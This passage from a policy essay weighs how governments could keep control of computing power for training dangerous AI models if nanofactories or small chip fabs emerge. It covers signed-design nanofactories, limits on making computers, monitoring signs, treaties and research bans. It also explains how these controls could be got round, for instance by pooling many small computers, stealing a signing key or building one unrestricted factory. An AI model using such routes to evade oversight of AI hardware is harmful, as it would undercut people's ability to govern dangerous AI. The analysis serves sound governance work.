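It is very uncertain how long APM would take to develop. Snodin guessed that researchers had come about a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so nanofactories would appear during a 30-year agreement only if research went about ten times faster. AI could speed up research somewhat even under the agreement. Barnett would allow people to keep using existing AI systems that are not catastrophically dangerous, and would ideally restrict only research into more general capabilities, so programs that design proteins could continue to improve.

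Snodin's guesses about feasibility and timing together imply a 10 to 35 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2110. The chance would probably be lower if AI development had been held back, because his median date allows for help from transformative AI. A ten-year agreement could reasonably treat nanofactories as a remote risk, but one with no end date would have to account for them.

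## Limits built into the manufacturing machines

Nanofactories that could copy themselves would defeat most controls on chips, so governments might do better to limit what the factories can make. In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the most effective safeguard would be "restricted" nanofactories, which could make only a narrow range of products that their designers might carefully widen over time. Nobody has tested such limits on a nanofactory, but there is some experience with similar limits on DNA synthesisers, 3D printers and photocopiers.

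### From runaway machines to restricted factories

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace the discussion of safeguards back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. People at first mostly feared an accident in which tiny machines fed on natural materials and copied themselves without end. In 2000, the Foresight Institute published guidelines that would make any such machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Other provisions dealt with theft and misuse. Designers were to encrypt a machine's instructions so that any copying error would scramble them, and systems that copied themselves were to keep records of doing so.

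Jacobstein (2006) turned the voluntary guidelines into scorecards in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, so that researchers, companies and governments could grade themselves from 0 to 5. He admits that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made the guidelines harder for people to accept. He also describes *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), in which Phoenix and Drexler argued that large-scale production does not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because a hierarchy of machine tools inside a factory can do the same work. Such a factory cannot escape, so the remaining danger is what its owner decides to make.

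*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed strict rules for nanofactories and lighter ones for most of their products. Phoenix and Treder thought that a nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven could safely go into people's homes. Most products would need lighter rules because they couldn't make more nanofactories. A car made by a nanofactory, for example, would be no more able to do so than a steel car. This division works poorly for computers, since a powerful enough computer can be dangerous without manufacturing anything.

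### How a restricted nanofactory would work

The owner would choose a product from a central library of approved designs. Each design file would carry a digital signature, a number that the library computes from the file's contents with a secret key. The factory would build a design only if its signature passed a check, and changing even one part of the design would make the check fail. This would prevent owners from making unapproved products, as long as the key stayed secret and the people approving the designs could tell what each product would do.

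A factory limited to a fixed set of designs would be fairly reliable but not very useful. Phoenix and Treder prefer one that needs a central controller's approval before each job. Designs could then carry conditions, such as allowing only doctors to order certain medical tools. If someone found a flaw in one model of factory, the controller could disable every factory of that model. In the strictest version, a factory that lost its connection would disable itself permanently, even if the cause was only a broken cable.

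Designers would work with a fixed set of building blocks instead of single atoms. Phoenix and Treder suggest blocks 1,000 atoms wide (about 180 nm in diamond), each containing a billion atoms. A block could contain a motor or a computer but none of the machinery that joins molecules, so no arrangement of blocks could make a new nanofactory. This assumes that the people who design the blocks never include that machinery.

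The blocks would do little to limit computing power, because anyone allowed to join computing blocks freely could build an enormous computer without designing a circuit. One block would have room for more than 500,000 gates at 10 cubic nanometres per gate, the size given in *Nanosystems*. That is many times the number needed to multiply two 16-bit numbers. A cubic centimetre would hold about 180 trillion blocks.

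Sensors in a sealed case would report any attempt to open the factory, and Phoenix and Treder expect police to arrest the culprit immediately. That might deter a criminal, but it would not stop a government from opening its own factories. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that converting a restricted nanofactory by hand would require tools about as capable as an unrestricted one. This argument is persuasive if the factory lacks the parts to make a forbidden product, but much less so if the factory could make anything and is restricted only by its software.

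Hardware limits of this kind would be hard to design for computer production, because a factory that could build only with carbon and hydrogen might still make mechanical logic or the transistor that Merkle, Freitas and Allis designed. Limits on making computers would therefore have to depend mostly on software and on the choice of blocks.

Phoenix and Treder would let owners copy their factories freely, because each copy would have the same limits. The Foresight Institute wanted designs to limit the spread of self-copying systems and make every copy traceable. If each copy needed permission, governments would know how many factories existed and could stop production when they discovered a problem. They might have to act quickly. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a nanofactory about a metre in size could make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling.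 At that speed, one faulty factory could become a thousand in under three hours.

Phoenix and Treder believe that existing cryptography, like that in smart cards and mobile phones, could make the control system "virtually unbreakable". The cryptography itself might be, but attackers usually try to steal a key or exploit a mistake in the device around it. Programmers had already defeated the copy protection on DVDs in 1999, even though film studios had strong commercial reasons to make it secure.

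### Why computers are harder to restrict than weapons

Few people have a legitimate need to make weapons at home, so a nanofactory that couldn't make them would lose few customers, but computers are one of the main reasons to want a nanofactory. Even Drexler's proposed medical devices, small enough to work inside a cell, would each contain a computer about a thousandth of the cell's volume. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) calls APM a generic technology that would probably develop in many sectors at once and be hard to confine to any one. Umbrello and Baum, who wrote the paper, expect APM's net effect through AI to be harmful, but its effect on the environment to be beneficial and perhaps larger. If they are right, a rule that allowed the environmental uses and blocked large AI computers would be very valuable.

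Weapons are also easier to recognise than computers built for dangerous AI. An explosive stores a lot of energy, and a gun has to withstand high pressure. A computer that trains a dangerous AI model may contain the same parts as one that forecasts the weather, only more of them or with different software. Phoenix and Treder suggest that an automated approval process could consider a design's computing power, but they do not say how much would be too much.

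### Three rules for making computers

The strictest rule would bar the machines from making any computers. Owners could still make solar panels, tools and building materials, and fit them with chips from ordinary fabs. They couldn't make the medical devices, which are far too small for an ordinary chip, and they would lose nearly all the savings on computing. A laboratory that needed the computing power of 1,000 H100s would spend about $30 million on chips, although by Drexler's figures a 100-watt machine could do the same work.

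A ban on making computers would also slow the spread of the factories, because each factory needs its own computer to read designs and check signatures. If factories could not make that computer, every copy would need a controller from an ordinary fab, and governments could count and license the controllers. The controller would work like one of Foresight's "vitamins". The factory would have to reject substitutes, though, because ordinary control chips are cheap and widely available.

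A less restrictive rule would allow the machines to make only computers below a set power. If the limit were 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly the power of a modern phone, most people would hardly notice it, and laboratories, hospitals and film studios could apply for permission to make more powerful computers. But a 30-day training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which 3.9 million permitted computers could supply if they worked together perfectly.

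Collecting 3.9 million phones would be hard today, but making that many permitted computers with a nanofactory could be trivial. Drexler says that a processor running at a billion cycles per second, with a few megabytes of memory, could fit into a cubic micrometre. If each cycle counts as one FLOP, a thousand of these processors would make one permitted computer, and all 3.9 million computers would fit into about 4 cubic millimetres, less than a grain of rice. At $1,000 per kilogram, they would cost between one and two cents. Cooling, wiring and power supplies would add far more volume and cost, but the limit would still achieve almost nothing on its own.

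Regulators could make the permitted computers harder to combine. They could require each one to weigh at least a gram, so that 3.9 million would weigh 3.9 tonnes and cost $3.9 million. They could also let each household make only 20 a year, so that making 3.9 million in a year would take the allowances of almost 200,000 households. They could limit the speed of data links too. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits. Two H100s in the same server can exchange that much data in under a second, but a link of 100 megabits per second, which is fast enough for video, would need more than four hours. Slow links would hinder such a cluster but would not rule it out, because of distributed training.

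Better software would also weaken the limit. If software improvements cut the computing needed for the same work to a third each year, about 4,000 of these computers could do the work of 3.9 million after a little over six years. Lowering the limit would not remove the computers that owners had already made.

The most permissive rule would allow computers of any size if they had on-chip mechanisms to report or license their use. Honest users could have nearly all the cheap computing they wanted, but they would lose some privacy and depend on whoever issued the licences. That dependence could become a serious problem if the licensing authority failed or a government used it against its opponents.

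Atomic precision could make such mechanisms much stronger than today's. Compact circuits for checking digital signatures need about 10,000 to 20,000 gates, which would take up about 2 to 4 per cent of the space in a building block. Every computing block could therefore check the licence itself. The Foresight Institute similarly recommended routing control signals throughout a device so that no part would work independently. An attacker could not open trillions of blocks one at a time and would need a stolen signing key or a flaw common to all of them, either of which would unlock every computer of that design at once.

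| Rule | What legitimate users would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No computers | Cheap computing and cell-sized medical devices | Strong incentive to build or buy an illegal factory |
| Only computers below a set power | Cheap large computers, unless they get permission | Owners can combine many small ones |
| Only computers with on-chip mechanisms | Some privacy and independence | One stolen key or common flaw could unlock them all |

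It would be sensible to start with a ban on making computers and relax it later, as Drexler suggests for nanofactories in general. Regulators could allow more computers after the factory's other limits had survived years of attack. Tightening the restrictions later would be hard, because factories and computers already in use would remain.

Rival lithography and small fabs do not need limits this elaborate, because their owners cannot copy the machines. US export rules issued in January 2025 already use a limit on transistor count for ordinary fabs. They presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless the maker can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The same rule could apply to small fabs if they become able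 to make advanced chips.

### Limits on real machines

Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences by comparing each order with known viruses and toxins, and many also check the customer. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT tested this screening, with the FBI's approval, by placing disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 delivered. The best software can do much better. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that updated screening programs caught, on average, 97 per cent of the AI-redesigned toxins most likely to work. Missing the other 3 per cent would be more alarming with a nanofactory, because it would deliver the finished product, while someone who receives dangerous DNA still has difficult laboratory work to do.

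The law on DNA screening has been patchy. A 2024 US framework covered only buyers with federal funding. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a new version within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of its Biotech Act. The US framework and the European proposal also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and are the closest existing equivalent to a nanofactory. Most of these machines make only short strands and use reagents from the manufacturer, which can stop supplying a suspicious customer. A nanofactory that ran on common chemicals would lack this safeguard unless its designers made it require a "vitamin" that only licensed companies could supply.

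Legislators have also tried to build limits into 3D printers. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printers sold in the state to block the printing of guns and gun parts. Legislators in Washington State and California introduced similar bills early that year. The California bill, as introduced, would have had the state certify the detection software. Software vendors claim high accuracy, but little independent evidence supports them.

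Detecting gun parts is difficult because many of them look like ordinary brackets or tubes. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95 per cent of gun parts but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless jobs. It would then block about 100 harmless jobs for every gun part. Printer makers would face constant pressure to relax the check. A rule for new printers would also leave out the millions that people already own. To avoid the same gap with nanofactories, the limits would have to be in the first ones sold.

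Banknote detection avoids the recognition problem because central banks print patterns on their notes for machines to detect. Many colour copiers and some image-editing programs will not reproduce a note if they detect these patterns. Central banks supply the detection software to manufacturers, most of whom adopted it voluntarily. Many colour laser printers also add faint dots that identify the machine, much like the records that the Foresight guidelines call for. These measures probably discourage casual counterfeiters, but they have not eliminated counterfeiting by printer. The US Secret Service attributed nearly 60 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in fiscal year 2013 to inkjet and laser printers, up from less than 1 per cent in 1995.

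All these machines make whatever the user wants unless they recognise something forbidden. A restricted nanofactory would make only approved designs, which is much stronger because it would reject an unfamiliar file by default. The advantage shrinks if users can submit their own designs for automatic approval, as Phoenix and Treder would like. The approval software would then have to recognise dangerous designs, as a DNA supplier does now, and an illegal computer would have no printed warning pattern to identify it.

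### One unrestricted factory

The main objection to these limits is that a single failure could defeat them. Mike Treder himself said that each tabletop factory "could make ten thousand more pretty quickly", according to the Foresight Institute's *nanofactory design study prompts concern*. Anyone who made one unrestricted factory could give copies to others, who would not need to defeat the safeguards themselves.

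The restrictions would therefore have to be extremely reliable. If a million restricted factories each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of being opened successfully, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first year. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the chance for each factory would have to be one in 100 million. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but identical machines share the same flaws, so a method that opens one could open many. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls.

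Phoenix and Treder reply that restricted factories should have a head start. If people could get a good restricted factory cheaply, few would want to develop their own, and the black market would be smaller. This works well for furniture and solar panels, but for computers it depends on the rule. By the low estimate given earlier, a ban on making computers would leave honest buyers paying 20,000 times as much as the owner of an illegal factory, which would give them a very strong incentive to cheat. A rule requiring on-chip mechanisms would leave almost no price difference, so people with nothing to hide would have much less reason to break it.

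A head start would also give lawful owners more computing power, because energy limits how many machines anyone can run. A lawful operator with a gigawatt would have a hundred times the computing power of a hidden illegal site with 10 megawatts, which would help with defence. But by Drexler's figures, the illegal site would still have about twice the world's present computing power, so it could train any model that exists today.

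Another response is to detect violations. A networked factory could report tampering as it happened, and inspectors could look for products without a valid signature. Jacobstein also wants active monitoring and an "immune system" of defensive machines that would find and disable illegal ones. That might work against machines released into the open, but a computer in a locked room would be much harder to find.

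The most convincing reply is that if every nanofactory descended from one restricted design, its developers could test the limits thoroughly before letting anyone make a copy. Umbrello and Baum point out that a technology is easier to govern while it is immature, although people know less about it then. Researchers have accepted rules at that stage before. Jacobstein notes that privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their genetic engineering experiments for review under US guidelines from the 1970s.

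A second group that developed a nanofactory independently would not inherit these limits. Phoenix and Treder think a second project would be far easier than the first, and far more dangerous. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but nanofactories could use carbon. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that governments could probably control access to existing nanofactories much as they control nuclear weapons, but that under current policy they had no effective way to stop someone from developing one independently.

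## Monitoring and agreements needed beforehand

Limits built into a nanofactory would have to be in the first one that anyone copied. Most other controls also need years of preparation. Governments would probably miss the early signs of new manufacturing unless they had decided beforehand what to look for.

### Working back from a date

The lead times for on-chip mechanisms that Ansari cites, 18 months to four years of development and four more years to become widespread, come from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty and the source of the regime that Barnett describes, in which the United States and China would lead other countries in banning large training runs. Scher and colleagues want mechanisms that could withstand a capable state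 trying to break them in secret, so they use a longer development time from the 2024 report, two to five years. They think owners could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

Treaties can take even longer. American and Soviet negotiators began the SALT talks on nuclear missiles in 1969 and signed an agreement in 1972. START, which involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, took nine years from the start of talks in 1982 to the two presidents' signing in 1991, and it came into force in 1994.

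The table shows when each kind of preparation would have to begin if small fabs started selling AI chips at the beginning of 2040. That date is an assumption for the calculation, not a forecast.

| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanisms, with old chips retrofitted | 3 to 7 years | 2033 to 2037 |
| On-chip mechanisms, in new chips only | 5.5 to 9 years | 2031 to mid-2034 |
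| A treaty at the pace of SALT | 3 years | 2037 |
| A treaty at the pace of START | 12.5 years | mid-2027 |
| A treaty at the pace of START, followed by mechanisms in new chips | 18 to 21.5 years | mid-2018 to 2022 |

The deadline in the last row has already passed, so governments would have to fund the engineering without waiting for a slow treaty negotiation. Companies can develop the mechanisms while diplomats negotiate, and a national law such as the Chip Security Act could require their use without a treaty.

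Rules for manufacturing tools would have to come before rules for chips. Suppose a small fab needs two years to install its machines and get them working. The toolmakers would then make their first sales in 2038. If they sold 100 lithography machines a year, and each could make the 9,000 chips a year estimated earlier, there would be 200 unregistered machines able to make 1.8 million chips a year by the time a law took effect in 2040. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips usually last only a few years, while chipmaking equipment can keep producing for much longer, so their draft is stricter about equipment sales than chip sales.

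Barnett warns that governments may pass a point of no return without a reliable warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. This is a good reason to begin the cheap measures now. The expensive ones are harder to justify for technologies that may never work, so it makes sense to tie them to measurable signs.

### Signs of change in lithography

The most useful figure for a lithography tool is the number of working chips it could make in a year:

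working chips per year = wafer layers per hour × 8,760 × chips per wafer × yield / layers per chip

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and yield is the share of chips that work. The earlier figures of 60 chips per wafer and 60 layers per chip cancel out. A small tool that printed one wafer layer an hour, with half the chips working, could make about 4,400 working chips a year. The single electron beam described earlier, which needs 11 hours to print one layer of one chip, could make 13 a year even if its lines were fine enough and every chip worked.

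Scher and colleagues propose letting people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without supervision. A tool that could make more than 16 such chips a year could supply a cluster large enough that its owner would have to declare it, so 16 a year is a sensible level at which to start registering tools. The export controls suggested earlier would start at about 10,000 chips a year, enough for a month-long training run at the EU threshold.

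Resolution matters as much as speed. The draft treaty covers chips made with processes of the 28 nm generation or better. Despite the name, the finest wires in such chips are roughly 45 nm wide, which is far finer than anything Zeloof made in his garage. A small, affordable tool that printed 45 nm lines would be the first serious warning, even if it was very slow.

Makers of small chipmaking tools have to advertise speed and resolution, so officials could learn both from sales brochures. Chipmakers keep yield secret, but inspectors could estimate it by comparing the number of wafers a fab buys with the number of chips it sells.

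China's EUV programme needs different measures, because the machines would belong to a state and would never be for sale. An EUV machine prints only a chip's finest layers, perhaps 15 out of 60. A Chinese machine running at 10 wafers an hour, a twentieth of ASML's speed, could print those layers for about 140,000 working processors a year at the 40 per cent yield reported for SMIC. Six or seven such machines would match the 880,000 American chips that the Commerce Department had approved for China by May 2026. Even a poor machine could therefore greatly weaken an export ban. Suppliers of photoresist and mask materials might notice the programme's orders, and laboratories that take chips apart could recognise those made with EUV.

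### Signs of progress towards nanofactories

The weight of what an APM system produces would be a misleading measure of its capability. A million microscope tips that each placed one carbon atom a second would make only about 0.6 billionths of a gram in a year, but that would be enough atoms for nearly 8 million of the assembly arms described in *Nanosystems*. Governments should therefore monitor how many tips work in parallel, how often they fail and whether they can reload their tools.

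The most important thing to monitor would be what share of its own parts a machine could make. Governments could count the machines by tracking controllers while each machine still needed one from an ordinary fab, but they would lose that check once a machine could make all of its own parts.

The levels in this table are suggestions, and experts would need to revise them as the technologies developed.

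| Technology | Sign | Who could see it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese EUV | First working chips | Laboratories that take chips apart, intelligence services | Seek an agreement that registers the new fabs |
| Chinese EUV | 10 wafers an hour with 40% of chips working | Suppliers of wafers and resist | Plan for export bans on chips to lose their effect |
| Small fabs | 45 nm lines and more than 16 working chips a year | Customers and rival toolmakers | Register every tool |
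| Small fabs | 15 nm lines and about 10,000 working chips a year | Customers, inspectors | Require export licences and inspect the fabs |
| APM | Reloadable tools that fail less than once in 10,000 transfers | Research funders, journals, outside laboratories | Pay another laboratory to repeat the work, and register similar projects |
| APM | A million tips in parallel, or one failure in 3 million transfers | Suppliers of microscopes, inspectors | License the equipment and settle the limits on future nanofactories |
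| APM | A machine that makes its own working parts | Staff, inspectors | Allow no copies until those limits are in place |

APM is far from reaching even the first row of the table, because the tools in CBN's experiments work only once and fail much more often than that row allows. Repeating those experiments elsewhere would be a cheap way to check whether the field is advancing as quickly as the company's papers suggest.

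Close observers may get some warning. Open Philanthropy reports that the experts it interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous APM capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely. They made an exception for a secret "Manhattan Project", but disagreed about how plausible one was. This is the judgement of about five people in 2015, several of whom had worked on APM for years. It also depends on researchers publishing their results. If AI systems did most of the design work inside one company, fewer people would know about the project and fewer would leave other jobs to join it. Open Philanthropy left open how much time would pass between the first signs of feasibility and actual use.

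### Registering, licensing and inspecting

Registration is the least burdensome option. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide registry that would track chips, critical equipment and components from production to the final user. For new lithography, the registry could cover finished machines, as well as parts that few companies make, such as special mirrors and electron sources. Tracking parts would be less useful against a company like Fab2, which makes even its own pumps and valves, so the registry would have to record the machines themselves. Universities would have to fill in forms for electron-beam tools used in harmless research, but losing track of the machines would be much worse.

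Export controls have greater drawbacks. They take customers away from young toolmakers, which might fail or move abroad, and they give excluded countries a reason to build their own tools, as critics of the Match Act argue. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, members could usually trade AI chips with one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues worry mainly that a country might join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave. Their draft would also allow a cap on annual AI chip production, so that no country could stockpile large numbers of chips before leaving.

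Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to monitoring the construction of new fabs, but they think that controlling equipment and materials, or inspecting the fabs, would take significant effort. They were considering today's fabs, which are visible to satellites. A fab the size of a shipping container would be much harder to spot.

Inspectors already have experience monitoring many sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left. Chips are smaller than missiles, and a chip's exterior reveals little about its computing power, so inspectors would need to test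 samples and see production records. Factory owners would worry about exposing trade secrets. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would need a special arrangement, but it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites without belonging to the treaty behind the inspections.

Undeclared fabs would be a bigger problem. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year per country, with access within 24 hours. If a country had 400 suspicious buildings, inspectors would need 20 years to visit them all. The United States and China, the two members of the treaty's governing council, would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The drafters rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to make up for these limits, which could work for large plants but probably less well for small ones.

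Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), proposes a similar agreement between the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories, overseen by an agency like the IAEA. Such an agreement would be manageable while only a few countries have these factories. If small factories could make AI chips, almost every country might qualify, so it would be easier to settle the rules before that happens.

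### Restricting research

The most drastic option is to stop people from inventing the new methods. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research that advances the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components", along with the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. They explain in their notes that the ban must cover new ways of making untracked chips, because today's monitoring relies on chipmaking being complex and centralised. A technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop.

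The wording would apply to Substrate, xLight and the Chinese EUV programme, and to small fabs once they came close to making AI chips. How it would treat APM is less clear. An experiment that places carbon atoms on silicon is basic chemistry, and could lead to a medical device as easily as to a processor. The draft also defines advanced chips as integrated circuits, and AI chips as a kind of advanced chip. A mechanical computer made of sliding rods is not an integrated circuit, so it might fall outside the rules however powerful it was. The technical body could propose a wider definition later, but defining the hardware by its computing power before anyone stood to gain from the loophole would be simpler.

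Enforcement would also be harder than for AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main chip companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They suggest monitoring companies rather than individuals, since a small group would struggle to build its own chip factory. That assumption would no longer hold if small chip factories became workable.

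American law already gives the government some power to keep private inventions and research secret. Since 1951 the government has been able to order inventors to keep a patent application secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the Act's secrecy rule violates free speech. A similar rule for chemistry would probably face the same challenge.

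According to a comment on an internet forum, choosing not to develop nanotechnology is a form of compute governance, just like choosing not to build more advanced fabs. On this view, if superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) turns out to be dangerous and to need much more computing power than exists today, not developing nanotechnology would help to prevent it. But if better software makes superintelligence possible on existing chips, a ban on nanotechnology would offer very little protection.

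The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the benefits of APM. Open Philanthropy expected APM to make computing, materials and medicine radically cheaper and better, and cheap solar panels alone could be worth a great deal. A ban would also end the open publication that observers rely on for warning. Researchers who wanted to continue would have to work in secret, most likely for a government, and secret work is the only case in which the experts thought a surprise was plausible.

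A successful secret project would give one government or company a technology that nobody else had. Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that APM could lead to an arms race, or to one country using force to stop another from getting it. The powers needed to enforce a ban could also be abused. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and centralising computers could help an authoritarian government, but think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be worse.

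Nobody is spending much on APM now, so governments can get most of the benefit of restraint without passing a law. They could fund small, open projects whose results everyone can check, rather than a crash programme. A formal ban would make more sense if a laboratory reached the second APM level in the table and a treaty on AI was already in force.

### What happened with uranium enrichment

Governments have already had to deal with a dangerous technology whose factories shrank. Making nuclear weapons from uranium requires enrichment, which raises the share of one form of the metal. The first large American plants used gaseous diffusion. The gas centrifuge, a smaller machine, later replaced it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) studies the effects of that change, and *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) repeats some of its comparisons. Early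 enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant could fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

American policy dated from the 1950s, when the tools for enrichment were among the most advanced in the world. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that this technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary industry caught up. He studied the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials, and that a secret programme would be extremely hard to detect. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently.

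Most of these countries never built a nuclear weapon. Italy and Sweden, for example, stopped once they had the technology. Kemp thinks many governments valued their economic and security ties with the United States more than a bomb they did not urgently need, and that international condemnation of nuclear weapons also discouraged them. He therefore wants policy to focus on why states seek weapons.

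Inspections remained useful after supply controls weakened. As of June 2025, 144 states allowed the IAEA to look for undeclared nuclear material, according to Scher and colleagues, and member states' intelligence helped the agency investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. The Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* notes that Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes and accept unconditional inspections, and that its centrifuge parts went to a nuclear facility in Tennessee. Libya is weak evidence for diplomacy, though, because Kemp also names it as a country whose own institutions held its programme back.

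Not everyone accepts Kemp's conclusion. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* calls his article well researched but points out that American experts have argued about supply controls since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to settle the matter. Kemp himself allows that technical barriers can make things harder for a badly organised state. It is also hard to know how many of the countries that stopped would have built a bomb without diplomacy.

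Small fabs resemble centrifuges in that they would replace a huge plant with a small one, and ordinary industry might gradually supply their parts. If the history of centrifuges is a guide, export controls could delay the spread of small fabs for a decade or two, and governments could use that time to negotiate.

The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. Nuclear diplomacy had to influence a few dozen governments, but companies and individuals would also want cheap computing power. Condemnation alone would deter fewer people, because a powerful AI model can earn a great deal of money and owning a nuclear weapon earns none. A state that can enrich uranium may still be far from having a weapon, whereas someone with enough computing power might need only a few more weeks to train a dangerous model.

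Nanofactories are the least comparable to uranium enrichment, because they could copy themselves and would not need a guarded material like uranium. Supply controls on enrichment lost their effectiveness over about 20 years, but controls on nanofactories could lose theirs within months once copies of an unrestricted machine had spread.

### If hardware controls lapsed

Governments would still have authority over the companies and people who develop AI. Barnett recommends that developers report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and that the law protect employees who reveal violations. Governments could also station permanent inspectors in AI companies, as American regulators station two at each commercial nuclear power plant. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to compulsory reporting or to protected channels for whistleblowers. These measures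 would work well for large companies with offices, customers and many employees, but would do little about a few people with a powerful computer in a basement unless one of them came forward.

Protecting model weights would matter more if computing became cheap, because anyone who stole a dangerous model could then afford to run many copies. Barnett and colleagues think securing weights against theft would take significant effort, but they see no technical obstacle to limiting the public release of dangerous models or giving access only to selected users. Researchers have also proposed models that run only on certain chips, and models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes, but neither idea has a working prototype. The first would also depend on the same hardware controls that had lapsed. Good security would force people who wanted a dangerous model to train it themselves, but it would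 not stop them from doing so.

Controls on use are easiest to apply when people rent computers, because providers can check who a customer is and cut off access immediately if something goes wrong. Ansari thinks identity checks are feasible in the near term, but a rejected customer could split the work between several providers. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview published by 80,000 Hours, describes a stronger measure called a "compute bank", a group of data centres under international management that would decide who could use them. Cheap private computers would make these controls easier to avoid, since their owners would not need to rent. Governments would then have to rely on measures like DNA screening, which apply when someone tries to turn a model's advice into harm.

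In the same interview, Heim says he does not expect any policy to keep people away from a given capability forever. He sees limits on computing power as a way to gain time, after which safety would depend on defence, with governments and large companies still having better models than criminals. He also expects that most people would not want to cause harm, and that many would have little interest in an old model when better ones were available. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, imagines defensive AI systems that watch the internet constantly and react too fast for people to follow. Heim thinks the work might remain more manual, but both find such a future more frightening than comforting.

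Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defence could eventually win, as it might in computer security, attackers could have capable AI before anyone had fixed the most important systems. Cheap manufacturing would make defence harder by increasing the number of possible attackers. If 10 million people owned a computer that could train a dangerous model and one in a million wanted to misuse it, defenders would face ten attackers. Stopping nine of them might be enough if the threat were fraud, but not if any one of them could start a pandemic.
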